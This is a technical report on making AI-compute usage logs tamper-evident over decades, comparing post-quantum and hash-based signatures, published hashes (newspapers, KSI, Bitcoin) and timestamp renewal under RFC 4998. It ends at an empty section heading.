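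However, the constants are not 1, and the exponent contains a factor that grows with the rank. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which formed the day before the release, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44 with the new algorithm. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still impractical. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, so the estimate is preliminary, but it could be wrong by an enormous factor without putting ML-DSA in danger.

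Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm's advantage also requires lattices of extremely large degree, whereas the US standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-DSA always uses 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on lattice encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the computation required grows with rank. Such an improvement seems to be the development to watch for ML-DSA signatures too.

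The result also weakened one argument for trusting structured lattices. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a defender of ML-KEM and ML-DSA who wrote in June that no known attack at the parameters in use beat generic methods by exploiting structure of rank 2 or more. Five months later, that claim was still true, but only because it was limited to the parameters in use.

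CIRG, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because delay would keep schemes in use that a quantum computer could break much more easily. NIST, the US standards institute, reached a similar conclusion on 3 December. It remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to migrate faster, but it also calls for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections now that AI provides stronger analytic tools (NIST, 2026). ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, endorsed the US government's call to migrate.

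This advice settles the choice between Ed25519 and ML-DSA. It is less clear whether ML-DSA alone is enough for a log that people will consult in 2040. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and it advises adopters to use the highest security level that each application can support. C2SP's cosignature format offers only ML-DSA-44, the lowest level. ML-DSA-87, the highest, has 4,627-byte signatures and a higher rank, which makes the new attack harder. A usage log could accommodate signatures of that size, but its designers would have to define the cosignature format themselves.

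### Signing every head twice

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. For a usage log, the obvious pair is ML-DSA and a hash-based signature, because the latter depends only on hash functions, which already protect the log's entries.

The simplest hash-based signature, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, shows why. To sign a 256-bit head, the signer chooses 256 pairs of random secrets and publishes the hashes of all 512. For each bit of the head, the signer reveals one secret from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. To forge a signature on a different head, an attacker needs at least one unrevealed secret, and so has to find a preimage of its published hash. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one head. SLH-DSA arranges an enormous number of small keys of this general kind in trees of hashes,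 so that one 32-byte public key covers them all.

Someone who could find preimages of SHA-256 could forge these signatures. But they could probably also replace log entries without changing the log's head, so the log would have failed anyway. This holds as long as the operator picks the SLH-DSA version that uses the same hash function as the log. Signatures from other families would add diversity too, but they have a worse security record. Fernandez recalls that Rainbow, a NIST competition finalist based on systems of quadratic equations, was broken in 2022 by an attack that takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

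A tree head with two signatures is stronger only if the verifier requires both, because a forger then has to break both schemes. If the verifier accepts either signature, breaking the weaker scheme is enough. If ML-DSA were broken in 2033, the operator couldn't dismiss a head from 2027 as a forgery if it also carried a valid SLH-DSA signature.

With both schemes, five cosignatures take up 51,380 bytes, or 450 megabytes a year at one head an hour. Signing with SLH-DSA-128s takes a fraction of a second, for about two million hashes. The greater burden is that every witness and operator has to protect two private keys, and auditors have to check two implementations. C2SP doesn't define a hash-based cosignature yet. However, its protocol already allows several signatures on one head, and clients ignore those they don't recognise, so an operator could add hash-based ones without disrupting existing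 software.

An operator could reduce the storage by signing every hourly head with ML-DSA and one head a day with SLH-DSA as well. The daily head commits to all the earlier entries, so their content would be safe. But if ML-DSA failed, the operator could disown the hourly heads in between and claim that an entry the inspector saw at noon was added only that evening, or that a different entry had been in its place.

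LMS, another hash-based scheme, has smaller signatures still. A version that can sign about a million times, enough for more than a century of hourly heads, has signatures of under 2,000 bytes, smaller than those of ML-DSA-44. But the signer has to count how many one-time keys it has used and must never use one twice, because two signatures from the same key can reveal enough secrets for a forgery. Restoring a server from a backup can cause reuse by accident. The operator of a usage log might also reuse a key on purpose, to claim later that an inconvenient head was forged. SLH-DSA avoids both risks because its signer doesn't need to keep a count.

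This reasoning also supports dropping the log's lattice signature altogether. The case is strong for a usage log, which produces few signatures and has room for large ones. The Block reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake saw the November results as vindicating Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to use only hash-based signatures. Keeping ML-DSA would still guard against a flaw in the SLH-DSA software, and existing log tools already support it. These practical advantages will matter less once C2SP or someone else defines a hash-based format.

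### Certificates that need no signature

Large signatures are harder for websites to accommodate. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) calculates that, with ML-DSA-44, a certificate authority's signature and two SCTs would add 7,260 bytes to a connection. This draft internet standard avoids most of that by reversing the order used in Certificate Transparency, where signing comes before logging. The authority keeps its own log and certifies an entry by adding it to the log.

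The authority validates a website's request, adds an entry to its Merkle tree and signs the new head, which certifies every entry in the tree at once. It then sends the log to cosigners, which act as witnesses. Some also keep a full copy of the log. The website receives its entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures, which together form a standalone certificate that any client with the cosigners' keys can verify. The entry contains no signature and only a hash of the website's public key, so larger keys and signatures don't make the log larger.

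A standalone certificate still carries several large signatures. After a delay, the website can obtain a second certificate for the same entry, without any signatures. The authority designates some tree sizes as landmarks, and up-to-date clients receive their hashes in advance. The website then sends only its entry and an inclusion proof that leads to a landmark hash, which the client checks like any other inclusion proof. For a tree with 240,000 entries, the proof has at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. A client without the right landmark hash needs the standalone certificate.

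Merkle Tree Certificates are close to deployment. Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that the company will adopt Merkle Tree Certificates as part of this shift. TrustFabric planned to finish its first software for these logs and their mirrors by late 2026.

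Batch certification would suit a usage log well. The operator could add the 240,000 entries that 10,000 chips produce in a day, obtain one set of cosignatures on the head, and answer later questions about any chip and hour with a few hundred bytes of hashes. In the web design, Benjamin and colleagues let certificate authorities delete entries whose certificates expired long ago, because browsers no longer need them. A usage log would have to drop this feature, since an inspector in 2040 may want the old entries.

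### Where the landmarks come from

A client can accept a certificate without signatures only if it already trusts the landmark. A browser would most likely receive its landmarks from its maker, in a download protected by a signature, so its security would depend on that signature instead of one in the certificate. Someone who could forge the download's signature could add a landmark of their own, and every false certificate beneath that landmark would pass the hash check. If the download relied on a classical signature, the client would gain no protection against quantum computers.

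The move is still worthwhile because one signature on a download can cover many certificates, so the maker can use a large hash-based one. The signature also only needs to resist forgery until the client has stored the landmark.

An inspectorate could use landmarks for a usage log and deliver them without a signature. An inspector who visits the operator once a month could take away the current root on paper. The inspectorate could then check any entry logged before that visit with hashes alone, even if the operator sent the entry over a network years later. Only entries newer than the last visit would depend on signatures, and those signatures would have to resist forgery for a month instead of decades. A customer or foreign government that can't send anyone to the site needs another way to get a root it can trust.

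## Timestamps from published hashes: newspapers, KSI and Bitcoin

People who can't visit the operator can get a root they trust if the operator publishes it where many others keep copies. The method is more than twenty years older than Certificate Transparency. Its inventors wanted to prove that a digital document existed on a certain date without trusting the office that timestamped it.

### Linking each stamp to the one before

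The simplest timestamping service receives the hash of a document, adds the time and signs the result. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, objected that nothing stops such a service from signing a false time for a client who pays for one. They proposed that each certificate should repeat part of the previous one. The certificate for request number n is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

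Here tₙ is the time, idₙ is the client's number and yₙ is the hash that the client submitted. The linking information Lₙ contains the previous request and a hash of the linking information before that, so the certificates form a hash chain. The service also tells each client which client made the next request.

Someone who doubts the stamp on request 57 can ask the client behind request 58 for its certificate, which must contain y₅₇, and continue to 59 or back to 56. To backdate a new document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients already hold, which requires a hash collision. The service can't issue a stamp for a future date either, because that certificate has to contain hashes that nobody has submitted yet. Haber and Stornetta remark that these limits don't depend on digital signatures, which only show that a certificate came from the service.

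The one remaining way for the service to cheat is to invent a long chain of clients and certificates and hope that the challenger gives up before reaching a real one. The scheme also needs clients to keep their certificates, so a second version links each request to the next k requests and lets the challenger ask any of the clients who made them.

Haber and Stornetta's alternative has no central service. The document's hash selects k clients pseudo-randomly, and each signs the hash and the time. The scheme resembles the witness cosignatures in the previous section, and it would fail in the same way if someone broke the signature algorithm.

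### A hash in the New York Times

A chain of invented clients doesn't help the service if the challenger can follow the links to a value the service couldn't have invented. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing such a value in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. They also replaced the chain between publications with a Merkle tree, so a challenger needs a short inclusion proof instead of every link.

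They still saw a use for chains. A company could chain its own accounting records, where the exact sequence matters, and send only the latest hash to a service that builds trees. A usage log can work the same way. Its hourly head becomes a leaf in a public tree, and the service learns nothing about the chips.

In a mailing-list post, May (1994) quoted a plan to close the service's trees more than once a minute and make the roots widely available. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). The article shows Haber in 2018 holding a New York Times with the current hash circled in red. Surety printed one hash a week among the paper's small notices. To backdate a document by a year, the company would have had to replace a page in every library that kept the paper.

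### Guardtime's KSI, with one calendar entry a second

The Estonian company Guardtime runs a larger service of this kind, called Keyless Signature Infrastructure (KSI). *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes how it combines requests. A customer sends a hash to a nearby server called a gateway, which puts all the hashes received in a short period into a Merkle tree and passes on the root. Servers further up combine these roots in the same way, and a central cluster obtains a single root for the whole world once a second.

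The cluster adds each second's root to another tree, the calendar, which grows only on one side. A root's position in the calendar gives its time. In a calendar of eight seconds numbered 0 to 7, the path from the top to second 5 goes right, left, right. Reading right as 1 and left as 0 gives 101, which is 5 in binary. Anyone who claimed that the same root belonged to second 4 would have to combine the hashes in a different order, which would produce a different hash at the top.

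Guardtime prints the top hash of the calendar in a newspaper. According to Guardtime's *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025), it does so every month. A new timestamp therefore has to rely on a signature at first, which the customer can later replace by "extending" the timestamp to the next printed hash:

| Step in checking a timestamp | Before the next printed hash | After it, once extended |
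|---|---|---|
| From the log's head to that second's root | Hashes | Hashes |
| From that root to the top of the calendar | Hashes | Hashes |
| From the top of the calendar to something trusted | Guardtime's signature | The printed hash |

If an operator could forge Guardtime's signature, it could present a false timestamp, but only for about a month, because after the next printing nobody could extend that timestamp to the printed hash. An inspector can therefore check entries more than a month old without relying on the signature, by requiring an extended timestamp for each one.

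In practice, checking a timestamp can easily end up depending on a signature again. Guardtime's software normally takes the printed hashes from an electronic file, which it authenticates with a certificate from a certificate authority. If the file's signature or certificate is classical, an attacker who can break classical signatures might be able to forge the file. The software also accepts a hash that the user supplies, so an inspector in 2040 could copy one from a newspaper in a library.

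KSI timestamps are given to within one second, but the hash printed monthly in a newspaper proves only that an entry existed before the printing. Trusting the exact second requires trusting Guardtime's clock and relying on people outside the company to have kept copies of the calendar, which Guardtime distributes almost as it grows. Without those copies, Guardtime could rewrite the past month before printing the next hash. The service also lost its status as a qualified timestamping service under EU law on 12 June 2025. Qualified timestamps are legally presumed to show the correct date, so a party relying on a KSI timestamp issued since then has to show in a European court that its date is correct.

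Operators can already timestamp ordinary computer logs with KSI. *Keyless Signature Infrastructure Provider (ksi)*, the manual for a module of the widely used logging program rsyslog, describes how to timestamp log records in blocks. A request usually takes one to two seconds. By default, a block has no size limit, and rsyslog requests a timestamp only when it closes the log file. An operator who keeps the default and starts a new file once a week would get only one timestamp a week, although the service could provide one every few seconds.

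### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

Jämthagen and Hell (2017), in *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure*, saw several limitations in the existing ways of publishing KSI's roots and proposed a blockchain instead. OpenTimestamps, free software that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd introduced in 2016, already used one. It works in four steps:

1. The user's program adds a random number to the log's head, for privacy, and hashes the two together.
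2. A public server collects such hashes from many users and builds a Merkle tree.
3. The server writes the root into a Bitcoin transaction, in a field for arbitrary data.
4. A Bitcoin miner puts the transaction into a block. The block's header, which is 80 bytes long, contains the root of a Merkle tree of all the transactions in the block.

The finished timestamp is a small file listing every hash step from the log's head to the block header. A checker repeats the steps and compares the result with the header in their own copy of the blockchain. They don't need the server, which may have closed by then, and have no signature to verify. Since each header contains the hash of the one before, the headers form a hash chain. All of Bitcoin's headers since 2009 take up about 80 megabytes, so an inspectorate can easily store them.

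Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who could forge these signatures could steal coins, including those a timestamping server uses to pay its fees. The theft would delay new timestamps but leave old ones intact, because a timestamp shows only that a root is in a block, regardless of who paid to put it there.

To insert a false root into an old block, an attacker would have to change that block's header and every later one. Each new header would have to satisfy Bitcoin's proof of work, which requires miners to try inputs until they find one with an unusually small hash. A block takes about 6 × 10^23 attempts, or ten minutes at the miners' combined rate of about 10^21 hashes a second. That is far fewer attempts than finding a preimage of SHA-256 would take, and Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 6 × 10^11 rounds. A quantum computer would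 have to run a billion rounds a second to match the miners' speed, but each round involves many thousands of operations in sequence. At a more realistic hundred rounds a second, one block would take almost two centuries.

An attacker who could rewrite the blocks would still need to find a second preimage to deceive an inspectorate that had stored the genuine headers in 2026. The newest blocks are more vulnerable. If a signature break made Bitcoin's price collapse, many miners would stop, and rewriting recent blocks would take less computing power. An inspectorate could protect itself by regularly storing a copy of the latest header outside Bitcoin.

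Bitcoin gives only rough times. New blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, at irregular intervals, and each block's miner chooses the time in its header. Other computers on the network reject the block if that time is more than two hours ahead of their clocks, or if it isn't later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, usually about an hour ago. A block time can therefore be off by an hour or two, and the OpenTimestamps program reports only the date.

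### A gap in the security proof

Cryptographers long assumed that a collision-resistant hash function made such schemes safe from backdating. Buldas and Saarepera tried to prove this in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* (2004) and found that they couldn't do so with the usual methods.

They imagined Bob, who steals inventions and works with the timestamping service. Before Alice announces her invention, Bob prepares a value r and has the service publish it. Once her description is public, he puts his own name on it, computes its hash x and looks for a chain of hashes that leads from x to r. If he finds one, his version will seem older than hers.

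A proof that collision resistance prevents this would have to turn any successful method of Bob's into a way of finding collisions. A single chain from x to r doesn't contain a collision. Running Bob's method again on a different description gives a second chain, from x′ to r. If both chains have the same length and the same pattern of lefts and rights, two different inputs somewhere along them must have the same hash, because the chains start with different values and end with the same one. If the patterns differ, x′ could be one of the values along the first chain, and there may be no collision.

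Buldas and Saarepera constructed an artificial setting in which a hash function resists collisions but backdating is easy. Their result rules out any proof that collision resistance prevents backdating if the proof treats the hash function and the attacker as black boxes, as nearly all such proofs do. The result doesn't provide a way to attack SHA-256.

Buldas and Saarepera's repair adds a small check: the service announces in advance which chain patterns are possible, and verifiers reject all others. The proof works when the number of patterns is limited. According to Buldas and Saarepera, no timestamping scheme in use in 2004 included this check, but by 2013 KSI had fixed the depth of its aggregation tree at 50 levels.

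The limit makes it harder for Bob to connect a new document to a root he has already published. If the hash is an ideal 256-bit function and the tree has M nodes, he can do this by matching the hash of any node, which takes about 2^256/M attempts. Without a limit, he could build a tree of 2^128 nodes and then need about another 2^128 attempts. A tree of 50 levels has only about 2^50 nodes, so he would need about 2^206 attempts.

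The proof itself promises much less. Buldas and Laanoja gave its best form in 2013 as roughly

S = 14 × √C × B^1.5

where S is the work needed to find a collision, C is the number of leaves in each round's tree and B is the work that backdating is then certain to require. With a 256-bit hash, S is 2^128, and guaranteeing that backdating takes 2^80 steps would limit the tree to fewer than a thousand leaves. For 2^50 leaves, the formula guarantees only about 2^66 steps, which Bitcoin's miners perform in a fraction of a second. A 512-bit hash would raise the guarantee to about 2^151, and a usage log could easily afford the extra 32 bytes per hash. Designers who keep SHA-256 have to assume that it behaves like a random function, a stronger assumption than collision resistance. Most cryptographers accept that assumption in practice.

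Buldas and Laur showed in 2006 that secure timestamping doesn't require collision resistance. A usage log still does, because its keeper might prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash.

All these proofs consider only attackers with ordinary computers. Truu (2020) notes in *Hash-Based Server-Assisted Digital Signature Solutions* that nobody had yet properly defined resistance to backdating by a quantum computer for timestamping schemes. The known quantum attacks on hashes need too much computing power to threaten such a scheme, but this is weaker evidence of security than a proof.

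### How long an entry stays exposed

A published head protects only the entries that already exist when the operator computes it. Newer entries have no protection until the next head appears. If the operator publishes a head every I hours and each head takes d hours to appear, an entry can wait up to I + d hours for protection.

With hourly entries from 10,000 chips, each performing 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, the amount of unprotected work just before the operator computes a new head is as follows:

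| Publication | Unprotected entries | Operations they record | Share of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.14% |
| Daily | 240,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 3.4% |
| Weekly | 1,680,000 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |

If hashes were printed monthly, as KSI's are, the cluster could finish a training run of 10^25 operations before publication protected any of the entries. Until a hash was printed, the record of the run would depend on Guardtime's signature and outside copies of the calendar.

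The delay d matters most for short intervals. If a newspaper needs the notice two days in advance, weekly publication leaves some entries exposed for nine days instead of seven. If an OpenTimestamps server waits three hours for a cheap transaction, hourly publication leaves some exposed for four hours instead of one. To record a head in Bitcoin every hour without that wait, an operator has to pay for its own transactions, nearly 9,000 a year. Even then, block times are too imprecise to show in which hour an entry was made, though the blocks preserve the order of the heads.

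Publication also makes a false entry permanent if the operator falsifies it before publishing the head. Suppose the operator publishes its head on Sundays and learns on Wednesday that an inspector is interested in Monday afternoon. It can rewrite Monday's entries and everything after them, then publish the new head on Sunday. The false version will still pass every check in 2040. With hourly publication, the operator would have had to falsify the entries on Monday afternoon, before it knew of the inspector's interest.

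Some operators know from the start what they want to hide, and shortening the interval between published hashes will not stop them. Haber and Stornetta expected timestamps to work well for business records because a company rarely knows which of its thousands of documents will later incriminate it. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Most entries in a usage log fit this description, including those behind a bill that a customer later disputes, but the entries for a forbidden training run do not.

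A published head gives only the latest time an entry could have been written. To establish an earliest time, the operator can include in the entry a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the newest Bitcoin block. An entry that contains the hash of a block from 3:00 and is covered by a root published in a block from 4:30 must have been written between those times, within the accuracy of the block times. The operator then can't prepare a month of entries in advance.

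Some designs make publication optional. QCIVET, an auditing system for programs that run partly on quantum computers, records each stage in a hash chain and can also anchor the chain outside the operator's control, which exposes an operator who rewrites the entire log. *QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) names two existing services that could provide this optional anchor, Sigstore's log and timestamps signed by an authority. Both depend on signatures. A root published in a newspaper or in Bitcoin would serve the same purpose without relying on a signature.

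### What publication doesn't prove

A published hash doesn't reveal who wrote the log. Anyone can buy a newspaper notice or pay for a Bitcoin transaction, and someone who has seen a rival's log can timestamp a copy of it. A KSI timestamp does show which gateway handled the request, because each gateway has its own reserved place in the tree, but someone still has to confirm which company was using that gateway.

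In *Efficient Quantum-Immune Keyless Signatures with Identity* (2014), Buldas, Laanoja and Truu proposed adding the signer's identity using only hash functions. In a later version by Truu, the operator generates a secret key for every time slot, such as each of the 8,760 hours in a year. It builds a Merkle tree over hashes of the keys and their slots and gives the inspector the root, preferably in person. To sign a head at three o'clock, it hashes the head together with the three o'clock key and has the result timestamped. It reveals the key only after that. A forger who then learns the key can't use it, because a new timestamp would carry a later time.

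This works only if the timestamp is already beyond dispute when the operator reveals the key. If the timestamp relies on a forgeable signature until the next publication, the operator has to keep the key secret until then. With a weekly newspaper, the inspector could identify the author of an hourly head only after several days.

Publication also doesn't stop an operator from keeping two logs, one that records 2,000 chips training a forbidden model and one that shows them idle, and publishing a head of each through OpenTimestamps every day. In 2036 the operator could produce whichever log suited it. Because of the random number added to each head, nobody could tell from Bitcoin that the second log existed. Truu's keys don't prevent this either, since the operator could use the same key for both heads within the hour.

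The remedy is to agree in advance on a single place to publish the log's head. A rule might require the operator to print it every Sunday in one named newspaper under the company's name, so that anyone could see a second notice. Tomescu and Devadas (2017) built a similar system, called Catena, on Bitcoin. Each transaction that carries a head spends a coin from the previous one, and Bitcoin doesn't let anyone spend a coin twice, so each head can have only one successor. Someone who could forge the operator's signature could spend the latest coin and add a false head, but could not give any earlier head a second successor.

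Publication also doesn't show that the entries are true. If the operator records at three o'clock that GPU-0417 was idle and publishes the head ten minutes later, an inspector in 2040 can be sure only that the operator made that claim that day. The claim may still be useful, because the operator can no longer adjust the log to match other evidence, such as a reading from the inspectorate's own power meter showing that the building was drawing full load at the time.

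## Signed timestamps and their renewal before a break

A published head may take hours or weeks to appear. An operator who needs a date sooner can buy a signed timestamp from a company known as a timestamp authority, which returns it within seconds. The date then depends on the authority's signature, and it becomes worthless if the signature scheme is broken before somebody renews the timestamp.

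### What a timestamp authority signs

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, defined the standard format for signed timestamps. To date a usage log, the operator hashes the log's signed tree head and sends a timestamping authority that hash, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a nonce. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, must not examine it in any other way, and learns nothing about the chips.

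The authority replies with a token. The main fields are:

- the hash from the request
- a serial number that the authority never uses twice
- the time on the authority's clock, optionally with a margin of error
- the nonce, if the operator sent one

The authority signs these fields together, with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The token must not identify the customer, so it doesn't show whose log it dates. The operator should therefore sign the head first and have the authority stamp the head and signature together, so that the token shows the operator's signature existed at the stated time.

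The signer fills in the time in an RFC 3161 token. These tokens are not linked to one another as Haber and Stornetta's certificates are, so anyone with the authority's private key can produce a valid signature on any hash with any date. With a large quantum computer, a forger could compute that key from the authority's public certificate.

According to Adams and colleagues, if an authority retires a key that is still secret, the tokens it has already signed with that key remain valid. If someone steals the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including honest ones from years before the theft. The authority may be able to identify backdated tokens if it kept a list of every token it issued, and a customer can guard against theft by getting tokens from two authorities. After a signature break, the list helps only if someone can show that it is older than the break, and the second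 token helps only if its authority used a different kind of signature. Adams and colleagues advise customers to have each token stamped again because every key has a limited lifetime.

### Two kinds of renewal

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned that advice into a procedure for archives that must keep signed documents for 30 years or more. The standard is also known as RFC 4998. Suppose an archive holds four signed tree heads, d₁ to d₄. It proceeds as follows:

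1. It hashes each one, which gives h₁ = H(d₁) and so on.
2. It combines the hashes in a Merkle tree until a single root is left. In each pair it puts the smaller hash first, so a verifier doesn't need to know which was on the left. Files that belong together, such as a document and a separate signature file, can share a node of their own.
3. It sends the root to a timestamp authority and receives a token, T₁.
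4. For each signed head, it keeps T₁ and an inclusion proof.

This produces an evidence record for each head. RFC 4998 doesn't limit the number or length of the hash lists in a record's proof, so it lacks the check on tree shapes that Buldas and Saarepera's security proof against backdating requires.

If the signature scheme behind T₁ is weakening, the archive uses timestamp renewal. It hashes T₁ and gets the hash stamped by an authority that uses a stronger scheme, which gives T₂. One new token can cover many old ones, because the archive can put their hashes in another Merkle tree. For three years of hourly tokens (26,280), each old token then needs at most 15 extra hashes, or 480 bytes.

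If the hash function is weakening, the archive needs hash-tree renewal. It chooses a new function H′ and computes for each signed head

h′ᵢ = H′(H′(dᵢ) || H′(Aᵢ))

where Aᵢ is all the existing timestamp evidence for dᵢ. It then builds a new tree from these values and has the root stamped.

The authority's signature ties the root to a date, and the hash function ties the records to the root. Hash-tree renewal repairs the second link, so it needs the original records. When only the signature scheme weakens, d₃ is still the only record anyone can find that fits under the root, so it is enough to prove that T₁ is old. When H fails, a forger may find a false record d₃′ with H(d₃′) = H(d₃). Stamping the old hash again doesn't help, since H′(H(d₃′)) equals H′(H(d₃)). The archive has to use the original record to compute H′(d₃), which d₃′ doesn't match. In Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*,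 which implements RFC 4998, the function for hash renewal takes the original data as an input, while the one for timestamp renewal works on the existing timestamps.

In a usage log, the signed heads are only the top layer of the original data. Old hashes also tie the entries to each head and the model weights to each entry, so the operator would have to rehash the entries and every weights file that an inspector might later ask for, which is possible only if the operator still has those files. Rehashing a thousand files of 500 gigabytes each would take one processor core about six days at a gigabyte a second.

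An inspectorate that holds only the timestamp tokens can renew them without seeing the log. This is useful because an operator with an incriminating log might prefer to let its timestamps lapse. Hash-tree renewal, however, requires the operator's cooperation if the operator alone holds the records.

### The same log restamped in 2030 and in 2033

Suppose the history of one usage log is as follows:

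| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2027 | The operator signs the day's last head with an elliptic-curve key, and an authority issues T₁, also with an elliptic-curve signature |
| 12 June 2030 | A second authority stamps T₁ and issues T₂, with a post-quantum signature |
| 1 March 2032 | Classical signatures become forgeable |
| 2035 | An inspector accuses the operator of having trained a forbidden model on GPU-0417 that afternoon, and the operator calls the log a forgery |

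The inspector has the entry for GPU-0417, an inclusion proof, the signed head and both tokens. A verifier would check them in this order:

1. The inclusion proof leads from the entry to the signed head.
2. The hash of the signed head matches the one in T₁.
3. The hash of T₁ matches the one in T₂.
4. T₂ has a valid post-quantum signature, which is still secure in 2035, and the date 12 June 2030.
5. T₁ therefore existed in June 2030, when nobody could forge an elliptic-curve signature. Its signature is genuine, and so is its date.

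The fifth step also applies to the operator's signature on the head, because T₁ covers that signature. The operator therefore signed the head by 3 November 2027 and can no longer deny having signed it.

The verifier also has to know that the first authority's certificate was valid, so the archive must preserve the certificate and the list of revoked certificates, preferably inside T₁, where T₂ protects them too. If the archive stored them separately, they would depend on classical signatures that someone could forge by 2035. The verifier still has to trust the first authority's clock and honesty in 2027, since a later stamp can't correct a false date.

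Now suppose that the archive doesn't get T₂ until 12 June 2033. The first four steps work as before, apart from the later date in T₂. The fifth fails, because someone could have forged T₁ at any time in the 15 months after the break.

| Claim in the 2035 dispute | Restamped in June 2030 | Restamped in June 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the log since restamping | Proved | Proved |
| The log existed on 3 November 2027 | Proved | Not proved |
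| The operator signed the head | Proved | Not proved |
| A rival log written in 2032 would fail the check | Yes | No |

In the last row's scenario, the operator could write a false log in 2032 showing GPU-0417 as idle, and sign the head with its own old key. It could then forge a token dated 3 November 2027, for which it would need to forge only the authority's signature, and have that token stamped in June 2033. The false log would then pass the same checks as the inspector's true one.

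To tell them apart, the verifier would need evidence from before March 2032 that doesn't rely on a classical signature, such as a published head or a copy the inspectorate kept in its own files.

### When the first forger keeps quiet

The example assumes that the verifier knows when the break happened, but the verifier may know only when it became public. If a government had a suitable machine in January 2030 and the public learned of one in March 2032, the restamping in June 2030 came five months too late to rule out a forgery by that government.

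Stolen keys pose the same problem on a smaller scale. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* points out that once a report of the theft has been timestamped, the thief can't get an earlier timestamp for a document. But nobody can distinguish the thief's use of the key before the report from the owner's. After a secret quantum break, every owner of a classical key is in this position, and none of them knows there is anything to report.

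Parker (2023), in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, argued that such a machine is very unlikely to stay secret, for four reasons:

- Companies are racing to build quantum computers for commercial use and have to advertise what they can do.
- The leading experts are few and well known, so people would notice if many of them stopped publishing.
- The machine might draw 125 megawatts, which is hard to hide.
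- Some commercial uses, such as modelling a chemical catalyst, seem to need fewer qubits than Shor's algorithm, so they should come first and give a warning.

Newer estimates weaken the last two. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. If Parker's power figure fell by the same factor, the machine would draw about six megawatts, less than 10,000 H100 chips draw. Breaking a key may also no longer be harder than modelling the catalyst, unless the requirements for chemistry have fallen too.

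Parker's conclusion still seems reasonable for a secret kept for many years. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, so a hidden machine would need to be almost 5,000 times as large. But a secret kept for a year or two would be enough to undermine the restamping in the example. The parties to a treaty on AI training would probably include the governments most able to build such a machine, and they might want to forge a log.

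Public signs of progress are also hard to interpret. Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits and published only a proof that circuits of the stated size exist, because they think it prudent to stop publishing details of improved attacks. Small demonstrations are weak evidence too. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It’s Too Late*, a commentator's blog post, notes that ordinary computers have broken a 117-bit elliptic-curve problem. Sceptics can therefore accuse anyone who reports a smaller quantum break of having built the known answer into the circuit, as apparently happened with the 15-bit claim that won Project Eleven's prize. By the time a demonstration is beyond dispute, full-size keys may not be safe for much longer.

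An archive should therefore renew its timestamps before there is any public sign of a break. Restamping early takes little work, because one post-quantum token can cover every older token. An inspectorate could also set a cutoff in advance, such as 1 January 2029, and accept a classical token only if it is covered by a post-quantum token or published head dated before then. The June 2030 restamping would fail this rule. A strict cutoff also rejects some genuine logs, so operators need years of notice.

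Frequent renewal with classical signatures does not protect timestamps against a quantum computer. *ELSA* (2018), a design for long-term storage, uses a schedule for medical records in which an archive renews its signatures every two years and replaces RSA with the hash-based XMSS by 2030. The RSA renewals deal with expiring certificates, but a quantum computer could forge all of them, so only the first post-quantum renewal protects against that threat.

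Because an algorithm might fail without anyone knowing, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms. An archive that renews in 2027 could have one record stamped with ML-DSA and the other with a hash-based signature, so that the second would still be valid if ML-DSA had been secretly broken.

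### Kao's audit records for AI

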